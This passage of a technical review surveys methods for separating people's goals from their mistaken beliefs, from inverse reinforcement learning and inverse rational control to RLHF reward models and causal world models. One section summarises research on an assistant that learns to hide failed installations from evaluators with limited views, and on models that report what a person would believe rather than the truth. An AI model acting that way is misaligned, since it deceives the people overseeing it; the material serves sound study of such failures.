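*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem with three unknowns: the reward function, the believed mechanism and the actual mechanism. But according to Reddy and colleagues, the paper's algorithm and experiments set the believed mechanism equal to the actual one. This allows the expert's actions to help estimate the mechanism when there are few recorded results, but it amounts to assuming rational expectations. Reddy and colleagues also tried a variant that allowed the two mechanisms to differ. On the grid with mixed-up buttons, it inferred rewards that were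 better than random but much worse than those from their own two-stage method.

A less rigid assumption is that the person's beliefs are probably close to the truth. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward function r and the belief q that maximise the average, over all recorded steps, of

log π(a|s) + λ × log q(s'|s,a)

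The first term is higher when an explanation makes the recorded actions more probable, and the second is higher when the beliefs it attributes to the person make the recorded results more probable. The researcher sets λ according to how accurate they think the person's beliefs are.

The two-treatment doctor shows how much depends on the reward function. Suppose the record includes outcomes, there is no confounding, and λ = 1.

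| | Believed survival on A | Believed survival on B | Bonus for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate when the reward is survival only | 90.8% | 86.8% | none allowed |
| Estimate when the reward may include a bonus for A | 90% | 95% | 0.09 |
| The doctor's real beliefs and goal | 96% | 92% | 0 |

With survival as the only reward, the method gets the four-point gap right but the rates themselves wrong. Many pairs of rates have that gap, and the method picks the pair closest to the recorded outcomes. Most of the error falls on B because fewer patients received it, so a wrong rate for B conflicts with less of the data. These errors matter if an assistant uses the estimates to try to deliver what the doctor expected. A would be the closest match for both prescriptions, so the assistant would give everyone A and survival would fall to 90%.

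If the reward function can include a bonus, the method gives the same wrong answer as standard IRL for any λ above zero. The bonus explains the choices, so fitting them doesn't require q to differ from the recorded outcomes. Wei and colleagues claim only that their assumption reduces the ambiguity "to some extent", and in this example it resolves the ambiguity in favour of rational expectations.

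In the paper's own small test, an expert crossed a 5-by-5 grid to one corner, and the true reward function put all the weight on that corner. The paper's method put 43% of the weight there with λ = 0.5 and 41% with λ = 10, but only 21% with λ = 0.001. With very low λ, the estimated belief included diagonal moves that the rules did not allow, most of them towards the goal, so the method partly attributed the expert's route to false optimism about the effects of each step. A conventional method that first estimated p and then the reward put 36% on the correct corner.

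Wei and colleagues are mainly interested in training robots from limited data, and their algorithms outperformed the alternatives in six of nine combinations of simulated robot and dataset. With a large λ, the recorded results largely determine q in situations that the data cover. Elsewhere, training pushes q towards outcomes that are bad for the robot's own policy, which discourages the robot from entering unfamiliar situations. This pessimism comes from the training objective, so it isn't evidence of what the expert believed. Wei and colleagues leave inferring beliefs from biased human demonstrators to future work.

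### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with animals, which can't report their beliefs. In inverse rational control, researchers assume that an animal makes the best choices it can, given a mistaken model of its surroundings. They then look for the mistakes and preferences that best explain the animal's behaviour.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) developed the method for a foraging task with two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. It has a changing belief about whether a box contains food now, and a more stable belief about how often food appears and disappears. The stable belief is part of the believed mechanism, q.

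The algorithm alternates between two calculations. It uses the current estimates of the animal's q and preferences to infer what the animal probably believed about each box at each moment. It then adjusts the estimates to make the animal's actions more probable given those beliefs. The researcher needs to see the animal's actions and the hints it received.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal with known mistaken beliefs. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the animal believed these probabilities were 0.20 and 0.10. Three steps after emptying the box, it would therefore put the chance of finding food at 44%, when the real chance was 37%, so it would tend to return too soon. An animal that found pressing the button less tiring might also return early. The algorithm could separate the two explanations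 because it assumed the effort was the same on every press, and it recovered the simulated animal's beliefs and preferences.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to continuous movement. In the task, a target flashes briefly on a virtual plain, and the animal has to steer from memory to where it appeared, while judging its own speed from the texture passing beneath it. The extended method first trains a neural network to act well under every combination of beliefs and preferences in a chosen family, then searches the family for the combination that makes the recorded movements most probable. This recovered the true parameters closely, again for simulated animals.

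Both versions rely on the assumption that the animal understands the structure of the task and is wrong only about some of its numbers. That suits a laboratory task, which the researcher designed and the animal has practised. But it seriously limits the study of blind spots, because a missing cause is an error of structure. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide were wrong about structure, since they thought that the extra heartbeats led to death.

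In an earlier version of the continuous method under the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) caution that a real animal may not belong to the family, even if researchers find the member that fits it best. If the animal doesn't belong, the researcher should add other possible mistakes to the family. The tests on simulated animals can't reveal this problem, because the researchers drew those animals from the family.

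### Doctors who change their minds

All these methods treat people's beliefs about the effects of their actions as fixed, though medical opinion changes over the years. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) tried to track such changes in the allocation of donated livers. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which the chooser sees some information, picks an option, learns how well it turned out, and moves on to an unrelated case. The inverse problem is to infer from the choices how the chooser's beliefs changed over time.

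Each time a liver became available, the decision maker chose which patient on the waiting list should receive it. Hüyük and colleagues describe each possible match by eight features, including the patient's age, the difference in weight between donor and patient, and whether the patient was on life support. They represent the decision maker's belief as a set of weights for how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the benefit of a transplant. The true weights stay fixed, while the decision maker's belief about them changes.

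They propose two algorithms. One assumes that decision makers learn from results as Bayesian statisticians would. For a single unknown quantity, such as the average benefit of one type of match, each new result changes the belief as follows:

new mean = (old mean / v + result / σ²) / (1/v + 1/σ²)

Here v is the variance of the old belief, which is large if the person is unsure, and σ² is the variance of individual results. The less sure a person is, the further their belief moves towards each new result. The record doesn't include the results, so the algorithm simulates values that would explain how the choices changed. The other algorithm assumes nothing about how people learn except that their beliefs change gradually.

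Because the Bayesian version assumes that people learn from real results, it can also estimate how their beliefs will change. Suppose the two-treatment doctor chooses A less often over the years, going from 88% of the time to 73% and then to 50%. If the doctor cares only about survival and β stays at 50, the believed advantage of A has shrunk from four percentage points to two and then to zero. Someone who trusts that results caused this change could guess that B is actually better before the doctor does, but the guess would be wrong if the doctor had been following a fashion.

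Hüyük and colleagues applied the gradual-change algorithm to American data on patients who registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020. To check its accuracy, they needed decision makers whose beliefs they knew, so they kept the features of real patients and organs but had simulated decision makers choose who got each liver. They took the true weights from a regression of real patients' survival times after a transplant.

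One simulated decision maker knew the true weights from the start, and six learned them in different ways. Some of these learned from results, one switched abruptly to the right weights as if a new guideline had come out, and one learned for a while and then partly forgot. The researchers compared their algorithms with several alternatives, including an IRL method that assumes beliefs never change and another that divides the record into periods and fits each separately.

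These checks cover a useful variety of learning patterns, but every simulated decision maker had the goals the model assumes. In real data, a weight can change for reasons other than a change in belief. Hüyük and colleagues suggest using their method to find out whether a new guideline has changed practice, but a doctor who follows a guideline without believing in it would produce the same record as one who is convinced by it. The weights therefore show what doctors acted on, and surveying transplant doctors at several dates would help show whether they also believed it.

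### Asking people what they expect

The school-choice study mentioned earlier, by Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020), shows most clearly what a survey can add. In New Haven, Connecticut, a family's best application depended partly on its chances of admission to each school. The researchers used families' applications and stated beliefs to estimate what the families wanted, then calculated what would happen if the city changed its admissions system.

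Wrong assumptions about people's beliefs can lead to wrong estimates of what they value. Suppose a family values its favourite school at 1 and a local school at 0.5, and can apply to only one. It thinks its chance of admission is 20% at the favourite and 90% at the local school, so it applies to the local school, where its expected value is 0.45 rather than 0.2. If the family is right about the local school but its real chance at the favourite is 60%, applying to the favourite would have been worth 0.6. A researcher who assumes that the family knew the real chances would conclude that it values the local school at least two-thirds as much as the favourite, rather than half as much.

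Under the alternative system, deferred acceptance, families do best to rank schools in their true order of preference, whatever they believe about their chances. Kapor and colleagues found that, given families' actual errors, switching to it would make them better off. A researcher who assumed accurate beliefs would have concluded the opposite. This makes sense because a system that rewards strategy lets well-informed families show how strongly they want a particular school, but is much less useful to families who misjudge their chances.

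A survey about admission chances is fairly simple, because each question covers one event that families have already thought about. Beliefs about causes are harder to collect. Ambuehl and colleagues compare three ways to collect them: asking for numbers, an explanation in words, or a drawing.

Asking people directly for probabilities requires the fewest assumptions about how they think, but the number of questions grows quickly. Asking "how likely is this, if someone sets those variables and leaves the others alone?" in every possible way takes 27 questions for three yes-or-no variables and 405 for five. The questions may also draw attention to causes that people had been ignoring, which could prevent the researcher from measuring what people normally overlook.

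Explanations in words avoid this problem, but researchers have to interpret them. In a study by Andre and colleagues, people wrote down what they thought had caused a rise in inflation, and two assistants turned each answer into a causal diagram. When one assistant drew a link between two factors, the other drew the same link 77% of the time. They produced exactly the same diagram only 51% of the time. When one drew a diagram with an indirect effect, the other drew the same diagram 21% of the time. Better software might make the diagrams more consistent, unless many answers are too vague to match a single diagram.

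Causal diagrams are quick to draw and look precise, but people may not mean what the researcher reads into them. Someone may leave out an arrow because they didn't think of it, not because they believe there is no direct effect. In a study by Ambuehl and Huang (2025), subjects spent 100 rounds with a system of three yes-or-no variables, then gave a full list of probabilities and also drew a diagram. The probabilities predicted their choices well, but the diagrams predicted neither the choices nor the probabilities. This is only one study, but it is a good reason not to treat a diagram as a record of the beliefs behind someone's decisions.

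In some studies, people described the true causal system more accurately when they gave a number for each link than when they drew a diagram, possibly because a list of links makes them consider every one. This accuracy isn't clearly an advantage for a researcher trying to explain past choices, since people may have worked out some of the links only while answering the survey.

Even a rough survey can correct a recommendation if the researcher combines it with data on choices. Suppose the two-treatment doctor believes the survival rates are 96% for A and 92% for B, but rounds them to 95% and 90% in the survey. The stated gap is then five points instead of four, so the bonus for A that fits the prescriptions is −0.01 instead of zero. A planner with the true rates would value A at 0.89 and B at 0.95, and would still recommend B. It would switch to A only if the survey understated the gap by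 more than five points, which would require the doctor's recorded answers to favor B by more than one point.

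## Reward models trained on people's comparisons

Many AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn partly from people who say which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect many comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, then train the system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

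The reward model gives each piece of behaviour h a score G(h). It is trained on the assumption that people follow the softmax rule, under which the log-odds of preferring one piece to another equal β times the difference between their scores.

People often compare clips (technically "partial trajectories"), which are sequences of situations and actions that stop before the task is over. Someone comparing short clips of a chess game will probably prefer one in which their side captures the queen, although they only want to win. Their choice includes a forecast of the rest of the game, which can be wrong. Whether the reward model learns the goal or the forecast depends on how its designers assume people score clips.

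### Three ways to score a clip

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three assumptions. In each formula, the sum runs over the actions in the clip, and s_T is the situation at the end of the clip.

- Partial return = Σ r(s_t,a_t). People add up the rewards they see in the clip and ignore what would happen next. Christiano and colleagues popularised this assumption in 2017.
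- Cumulative advantage = Σ [Q*(s_t,a_t) − V*(s_t)]. Here Q* is the value of the action taken and V* is the value of the best action available, both assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. A flawless clip scores zero. Knox and colleagues proposed this score with the sign reversed, as regret.
- Bootstrapped return = Σ r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T). People add up the rewards in the clip and then add their own estimate, V, of what would follow. The estimate can be wrong.

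Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells with the treasure in cell 7. Reaching the treasure adds 10 to the robot's reward, and each step subtracts 1. The robot starts in cell 2. Clip A shows it taking one step left to cell 1, and clip B shows it taking two steps right to cell 4.

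| Score | Clip A (left) | Clip B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, whatever the person believes | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, if the person knows there is a wall | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, if the person thinks the row wraps around | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return, if the person knows there is a wall | 3 | 5 |
| Bootstrapped return, if the person thinks the row wraps around | 8 | 5 |

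Partial return predicts that everyone prefers A, because A is shorter. The other two scores predict that a well-informed person prefers B by 2 points and that the mistaken person prefers A by 3. At β = 1, the mistaken person would choose A about 95% of the time.

Suppose a robot that knows about the wall learns from the mistaken person's choices. If it assumes partial return, it can explain the preference only by the rewards inside the clips. Since each of the two steps right has a reward of −1, the step left would have to have a reward of +1 instead of −1. If the robot assumes cumulative advantage, it also assumes that the person knows about the wall, so it infers a large reward at the left end of the row. Either way, the robot learns to value going left for its own sake.

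A robot that assumes bootstrapped return can explain the preference by a high V for cell 1, which the person thinks is one step from the treasure, and leave the reward function unchanged. It then discards V, plans with the real layout, and goes right.

The robot can separate r from V because some pairs of clips end in the same cell. One clip might go from cell 3 to cell 4, and another from cell 2 through cell 3 to cell 4. V(4) is the same for both and cancels, so the person prefers the shorter clip by the penalty for one step. Once the robot knows the step penalties, it can work out the differences in V from clips that end in different cells.

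Comparing clips avoids much of the ambiguity between beliefs and goals in records of actions, because a clip shows what each action led to. The doctor with two treatments had to forecast survival before prescribing. If we show the doctor one patient who received A and survived and another who received B and survived, the doctor has nothing to forecast. A doctor who cares only about survival would be indifferent between the two cases. One who valued prescribing A as much as nine percentage points of survival would choose the first case about 99% of the time at β = 50.

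### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms. The first, which concerns what people want, requires that some reward function correctly ranks all the endless futures a person might face, including gambles between them, by expected total reward.

The second axiom requires the person to imagine every clip continuing under the same policy and mechanism, and to prefer one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the future they imagine after the first to the one they imagine after the second. The imagined mechanism can be wrong to any degree, but the person must believe that, in the very long run, the share of time spent in each situation doesn't depend on the clip.

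If both axioms hold, some pair of r and V reproduces all the person's preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return. In every such pair, r also gives the person's ranking of endless futures. The proof subtracts the average reward in the person's imagined future from every reward. False beliefs change that average, but subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which future is better. False beliefs otherwise affect only V, which the learner can discard.

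The condition about the long run matters for safety. A person does not satisfy it if they think that a wrong choice could ruin things permanently while a right one would keep them good.

In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered their shared reward function from either person's choices. When no pair of clips ended in the same cell, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot of data for a reward function with 25 values. It learned faster when both clips in every pair ended in the same cell.

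The simulated people chose by the bootstrapped return because the researchers programmed them to. The theorem and the experiment therefore leave open whether real people do. Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens if they don't, given unlimited comparisons:

| How people actually score clips | Goal recovered assuming partial return? | Assuming cumulative advantage? | Assuming bootstrapped return? |
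|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped assumption does at least as well as the others in every row, but the middle row is a serious exception. Someone who scores by cumulative advantage grades each action by the result they expected from it, even if the clip shows a different one. If the robot in cell 1 pushes left and hits the wall, a person who believes in wrapping would still give it full marks. That seems unlikely here, because a viewer would probably notice the wall and change their mind, which none of the three models allows for. It is more plausible in medicine, where people often defend a decision as right even though the patient died.

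The bottom row shows that a reward model can be wrong even when people's forecasts are accurate. Suppose action a is worth 0 and action a' is worth 0.5, but the clip with a ends in a situation worth 1 and the clip with a' ends in one worth −1. People will prefer the first clip, because its total is 1 and the second clip's is −0.5. If such pairs are common in the data, a model that assumes partial return will assign a the higher reward. Christiano and colleagues had already observed that reward functions learned on this assumption reflected rewards that people anticipated, which is evidence that people consider what will happen after a clip ends.

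### Beliefs about what the system can do

A forecast of what happens after a clip depends on how the world works and on who is acting. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who is acting. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. A labeler (a person who provides comparisons) who overestimates the car's driving ability will recommend the short road, and the car may then drive off the cliff.

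Their belief-based model replaces the perfect driver in the cumulative advantage with the driver the labeler has in mind:

score = Σ γ^t × A(s_t,a_t)

A(s_t,a_t) is the value of the action minus the average value of the actions the imagined driver would take in that situation. Both values assume that this driver takes over afterwards.

According to Dandekar and colleagues, labelers should ideally judge by what the system will be able to do after training, since assuming perfection can lead it into situations it can't handle. They also bound the cost of getting this wrong. If a labeler misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained system's expected return falls by at most

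δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 could cause a loss of up to 10, in the worst case where the system spends all its time in the situation the labeler misjudged. The proof assumes single-step clips, labelers who always choose consistently, and a system that follows every comparison and learns about each situation separately. A neural network may generalize one mistaken comparison to many similar situations, which the bound doesn't cover.

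When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues use the largest δ. This is correct if the errors concern different situations. But if someone overrates one option and underrates its rival in the same situation, as the two-treatment doctor does, the errors add up. The doctor's errors of 6 and 3 points could reverse a true gap of up to 9 points, not just 6.

They tested the idea on a simulated 7-by-7 grid with cliffs. The agent took random steps some fraction of the time, and a simulated labeler had a correct or incorrect belief about how often. When the agent never took random steps, a labeler who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while one who expected them half the time produced 3.47. When the agent did take random steps half the time, a labeler who expected none produced −8.45, while one with the correct belief produced −7.36. But when the agent took random steps 10%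 of the time, a labeler who expected none produced 3.11, higher than the 1.47 from one with the correct belief.

### Priming people who judge a self-driving car

Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. One group watched a simulated car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and left less room for error, while the other drove more cautiously.

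Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. They kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for cautious driving than the weaker one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

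The result shows that what people have seen a system do can change how they judge other clips of it. The change may not have come from their beliefs about this particular car, because a video of crashes might make anyone more cautious about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants what the car still needed to learn and used GPT-4 to rate the answers. People who had seen the crashes expressed more concern about safety, which supports the explanation based on beliefs but doesn't rule out a general change of mood. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers discarded so many participants and all the less confident answers.

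The practical advice is to show labelers representative examples of the system's current behaviour, and to update those examples as training continues. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a developer could also choose examples that steer labelers towards the answers it wants.

### Inferring what raters believe about a robot

When nobody can correct the labelers' beliefs, a researcher can try to estimate them along with the reward function. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do this with ratings instead of comparisons. They assume that a person works out what the robot ought to do, given the person's own goal and beliefs about the robot, and then rates it by how closely it complies:

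expected rating = highest rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_n|s_n))^(1/n)

Here π is the softmax policy the person thinks the robot should follow. If the robot takes three steps that have probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 under that policy, it gets about 40% of the highest rating. Like the cumulative advantage, this rule compares actions with an ideal policy that the person imagines.

In one simulation, the rater wrongly believed that the effects of a robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. The method recovered the broad pattern of rewards. Two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned nearly the reverse, and their estimated rewards were about twice as far from the true rewards.

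Gong and Zhang then asked people to rate a coffee-fetching robot that could carry an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a mobile one, and both gave the same seven demonstrations. After the checks, 12 valid responses remained for each robot. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had designed the task so that it was less likely to spill. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

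The method's estimates agreed with both stated differences. A version that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct inferred that people cared less about the humanoid getting wet. This illustrates well how a false belief can look like a preference, but 24 people are too few to show how reliable the correction is. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that ratings alone cannot determine both beliefs and preferences, so the estimates partly reflect the method's starting assumptions.

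### Regret in the training of language models

Language models write answers step by step, so a judgment of a half-finished answer also involves a forecast. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, therefore train models on the assumption that people prefer the text with less regret. They score each step o, following a text x, as

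α × [log(π*(o|x) / π_ref(o|x)) − D]

π* is the policy that training aims for, π_ref is the model's policy before this training, and α is a constant. D measures how far the system that wrote the text would go on to depart from π*. A promising step therefore scores lower if its author was likely to continue badly. Without D, the score is the one used by direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

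The new method usually beat DPO. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it won 60.1% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 44.5% for DPO. KTO, a method based on how people weigh gains and losses, scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 63.9%, but lower on some other tests.

These results give little evidence about whether people judge by regret, because the training comparisons were synthetic, other language models judged the answers on the preference benchmarks, and the preferred answer in the mathematics tests was the correct one. Marklund and Van Roy's analysis also suggests that a regret model trained on human labelers' choices would recover their goals only if their forecasts were right. Benchmarks would not reveal the error if the judges made the same mistaken forecasts as the labelers.

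### Evaluators who cannot see everything

People may also be wrong about what has already happened. A person who asks an AI assistant to install software may see only a short log of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such an evaluator as someone who sees an observation o, forms a belief B(h|o) about what the assistant actually did, and judges by the expected value:

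apparent value of o = Σ B(h|o) × G(h), summed over everything the assistant might have done

Standard RLHF assumes that people see everything. It therefore learns the apparent value and trains the assistant to look good.

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install a program and can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the program, the evaluator can't tell whether the installation failed with its errors hidden or the assistant never tried. The following values are made up, and the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely.

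| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | Success | 10 | 10 |
| It failed and the error is visible | An error | −5 | −5 |
| It failed and the error is hidden | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| The assistant did not try | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

If half of all attempts succeed, trying with errors visible is worth 2.5 on average and trying with errors hidden is worth 2. But trying with errors hidden appears to the evaluator to be worth 3.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. Showing errors would look better only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

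Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better by making people overestimate it more. Evaluators who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices real performance so that people underestimate it less. For example, an evaluator who assumes that any work missing from the log wasn't done may train the assistant to produce long logs that the evaluator doesn't want to read.

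Lang and colleagues assume that the same behaviour always produces the same observation. They prove that if no truly best policy looks best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best one.

The problem would disappear if evaluators knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, because their estimates would then be right on average. But training keeps changing the policy. As the assistant learns to hide errors, an empty log becomes a stronger sign of failure, and evaluators who don't update how likely they think failure is when they see one will be more and more mistaken.

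Some evidence comes from real systems. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues reported that evaluators had misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. Lang and colleagues also point to two 2024 papers, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, which found that deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had limited information or time.

### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

If developers knew what evaluators believe when they see each observation, they could build those beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the version that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

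It failed in the other case because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A reward model can fit those choices perfectly while giving an enormous value to success with hidden errors and a correspondingly low value to success without them.

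Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than the worst cases for inverse reinforcement learning, but the researcher still needs a good estimate of people's beliefs, which differ from person to person. Nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about. Lang and Forré later wrote a paper on evaluators' beliefs, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025).

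Reddy and colleagues' method would be hard to use here because it needs tasks with known goals, and developers use RLHF mostly because they can't write down what people want.

### Judging after the consequences

Another approach is to spare evaluators from having to forecast outcomes. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) proposes that they give feedback after seeing simulated consequences of what an AI system did or advised. Answers that merely sound promising should then be rated lower, because evaluators judge the simulated results.

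When asked directly to choose between the two treatments, the doctor prefers A in 88% of comparisons. Suppose the doctor instead sees one simulated patient on each treatment, drawn from the true survival rates, and picks the treatment with the better result, or picks at random if the results are the same. Only the patient on B survives in 9.5% of pairs, and only the patient on A survives in 4.5%, so the doctor picks B 52.5% of the time. B is the better treatment, but it would take more than 1,500 comparisons to distinguish this preference reliably from an even split. Showing the results for 1,000 simulated patients on each treatment would make the difference obvious at once.

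The simulation has to be accurate, though. If it used the survival rates the doctor believes in, the doctor would pick A 52% of the time, and the feedback would confirm the mistake. Hindsight feedback therefore depends on the accuracy of the simulator's design and data rather than on the evaluator's beliefs.

Real outcomes avoid this problem but can take years to arrive. Lang and colleagues credit Mallen and Belrose with a cheaper compromise, which combines many judgments based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on a full investigation.

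### Saying what is true or what a person would think

An evaluator could also ask the system what happened, but in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why the answer may not help. A model trained to answer questions could become what they call a direct translator, which reports what it has worked out about the situation. It could instead become a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the evidence they have and gives that as its answer.

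The assistant that hid a failed installation might leave a log that makes it look as if everything worked. If asked whether the program is installed, a direct translator would answer no, while a human simulator would answer yes because someone reading the log would believe it was installed.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 answers as right or wrong and get 30 of them wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches only 970, so training favours the simulator. If the developers remove the 30 mistaken labels, both models fit the remaining 970 equally well. Which one training produces then depends on other factors, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

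Developers can test a reward model on cases where they know the truth but an ordinary evaluator would be fooled. A model fails if it repeats the evaluator's mistake, but one that passes might be simulating a better-informed person, such as the developer who designed the test, and could still be wrong where that person is wrong. This is quite possible, since the neural network Maia-2 already predicts the moves of chess players at many skill levels.

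In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described extracting what a model has learned as an unsolved problem. Developers would have to identify that knowledge and translate it into concepts people use, and a model that predicts events well may not represent them using those concepts. If developers succeeded, they would no longer need to estimate what evaluators believe, but the answers would be only as accurate as the model's representation of how outcomes come about.

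## When choices do reveal how outcomes come about

The doctor choosing between two treatments is a poor source of survival rates because the doctor's beliefs are wrong. Someone who chooses well across a wide range of situations must have roughly correct beliefs, at least about whatever affects those choices. An observer who sees enough of these choices can work out how the outcomes actually come about.

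### Finding the switch point

Suppose we offer the doctor a choice between treatment A and a lottery in which the patient survives with a known probability, c. Assume the doctor cares only about survival and always takes the option that looks better. When c is low, the doctor picks A. As we raise c, the doctor switches to the lottery at 96%, which is the survival rate the doctor believes A has.

So far, this only measures q, the believed mechanism. Regret connects q to p, the actual mechanism. A actually saves 90% of patients, so when c is between 90% and 96%, the doctor picks A although the lottery is better, and loses c − 90%, which approaches six percentage points as c approaches 96%. B saves 95%, but the doctor believes it saves 92%, so the doctor gives up B for a lottery just above 92% and loses almost three points.

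Whatever the size of the doctor's error, some offer exists on which the doctor loses nearly that much. If the doctor's regret is at most δ on every such offer, then

|switch point − true survival rate| ≤ δ

A doctor whose regret never exceeds one point would have to switch somewhere between 89% and 91%.

A good average is much weaker evidence. If we spread the offers for A evenly from c = 0 to c = 1, the doctor loses only 0.06²/2 = 0.0018 per offer on average, or about a fifth of a percentage point, because the six-point error doesn't change the doctor's choice on most offers.

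The argument is also hard to use for measuring survival rates, because to check the doctor's regret on these offers, we would already need to know how many patients survive on A. It is more useful for showing what a competent person must know.

### Adapting to known changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a similar result for whole causal diagrams. It considers an agent, meaning any person or system that makes choices, whose goal the observer knows. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The agent then has to choose well without practising in the new conditions.

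The agent must handle changes to every variable in the environment. A change can set a variable to a fixed value, such as no fever for anyone, or alter it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding one degree to everyone's temperature. The theorem also requires the agent to handle random mixtures, which apply different changes with known probabilities. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine the outcome. Predicting whether a patient will relapse meets this condition, but prescribing a drug doesn't.

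If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects its success, including variables it never observes. The exceptions are environments with finely tuned numbers, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the results but not their average.

The proof also involves finding switch points. Suppose half the patients on a ward have a fever, and 50% of those with a fever relapse, compared with 10% of those without, so the overall relapse rate is 30%. A doctor who can't tell which patients have a fever predicts whether each patient will relapse, and we score the predictions for accuracy. We want to know whether fever causes relapse or is only a sign of an infection that does.

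Now suppose a drug suppresses everyone's fever. If fever causes relapse, the relapse rate falls to 10%. If fever is only a sign, the rate stays at 30%. The best prediction is "no relapse" in both cases, so this change reveals nothing by itself. But suppose that something else also makes a known share, m, of the patients relapse for certain. If the relapse rate would otherwise be x, it is now m + (1 − m)x, and the best prediction switches to "relapse" when this reaches one half:

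m = (½ − x) / (1 − x)

The switch comes at 44% if x is 10% and at 29% if x is 30%. A doctor who switches at 44% is acting as if fever causes relapse. If fever doesn't cause relapse, about 61% of patients relapse just before that point, while the doctor predicts that none will. The wrong arrow in the doctor's causal diagram lowers accuracy by up to 22 percentage points. It doesn't lower accuracy on the original ward, where the doctor would correctly predict "no relapse" with either diagram.

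When the agent's regret is small but not zero, the possible error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can still choose with small regret after such changes, and that the regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received a treatment that cures some hidden diseases and has side effects. To assess these patients' risks well from the first day, the doctor, or a medical AI system in the same position, would have to know roughly how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

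Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold also for decisions that change the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which appears from its title to make this extension.

### Pursuing many goals

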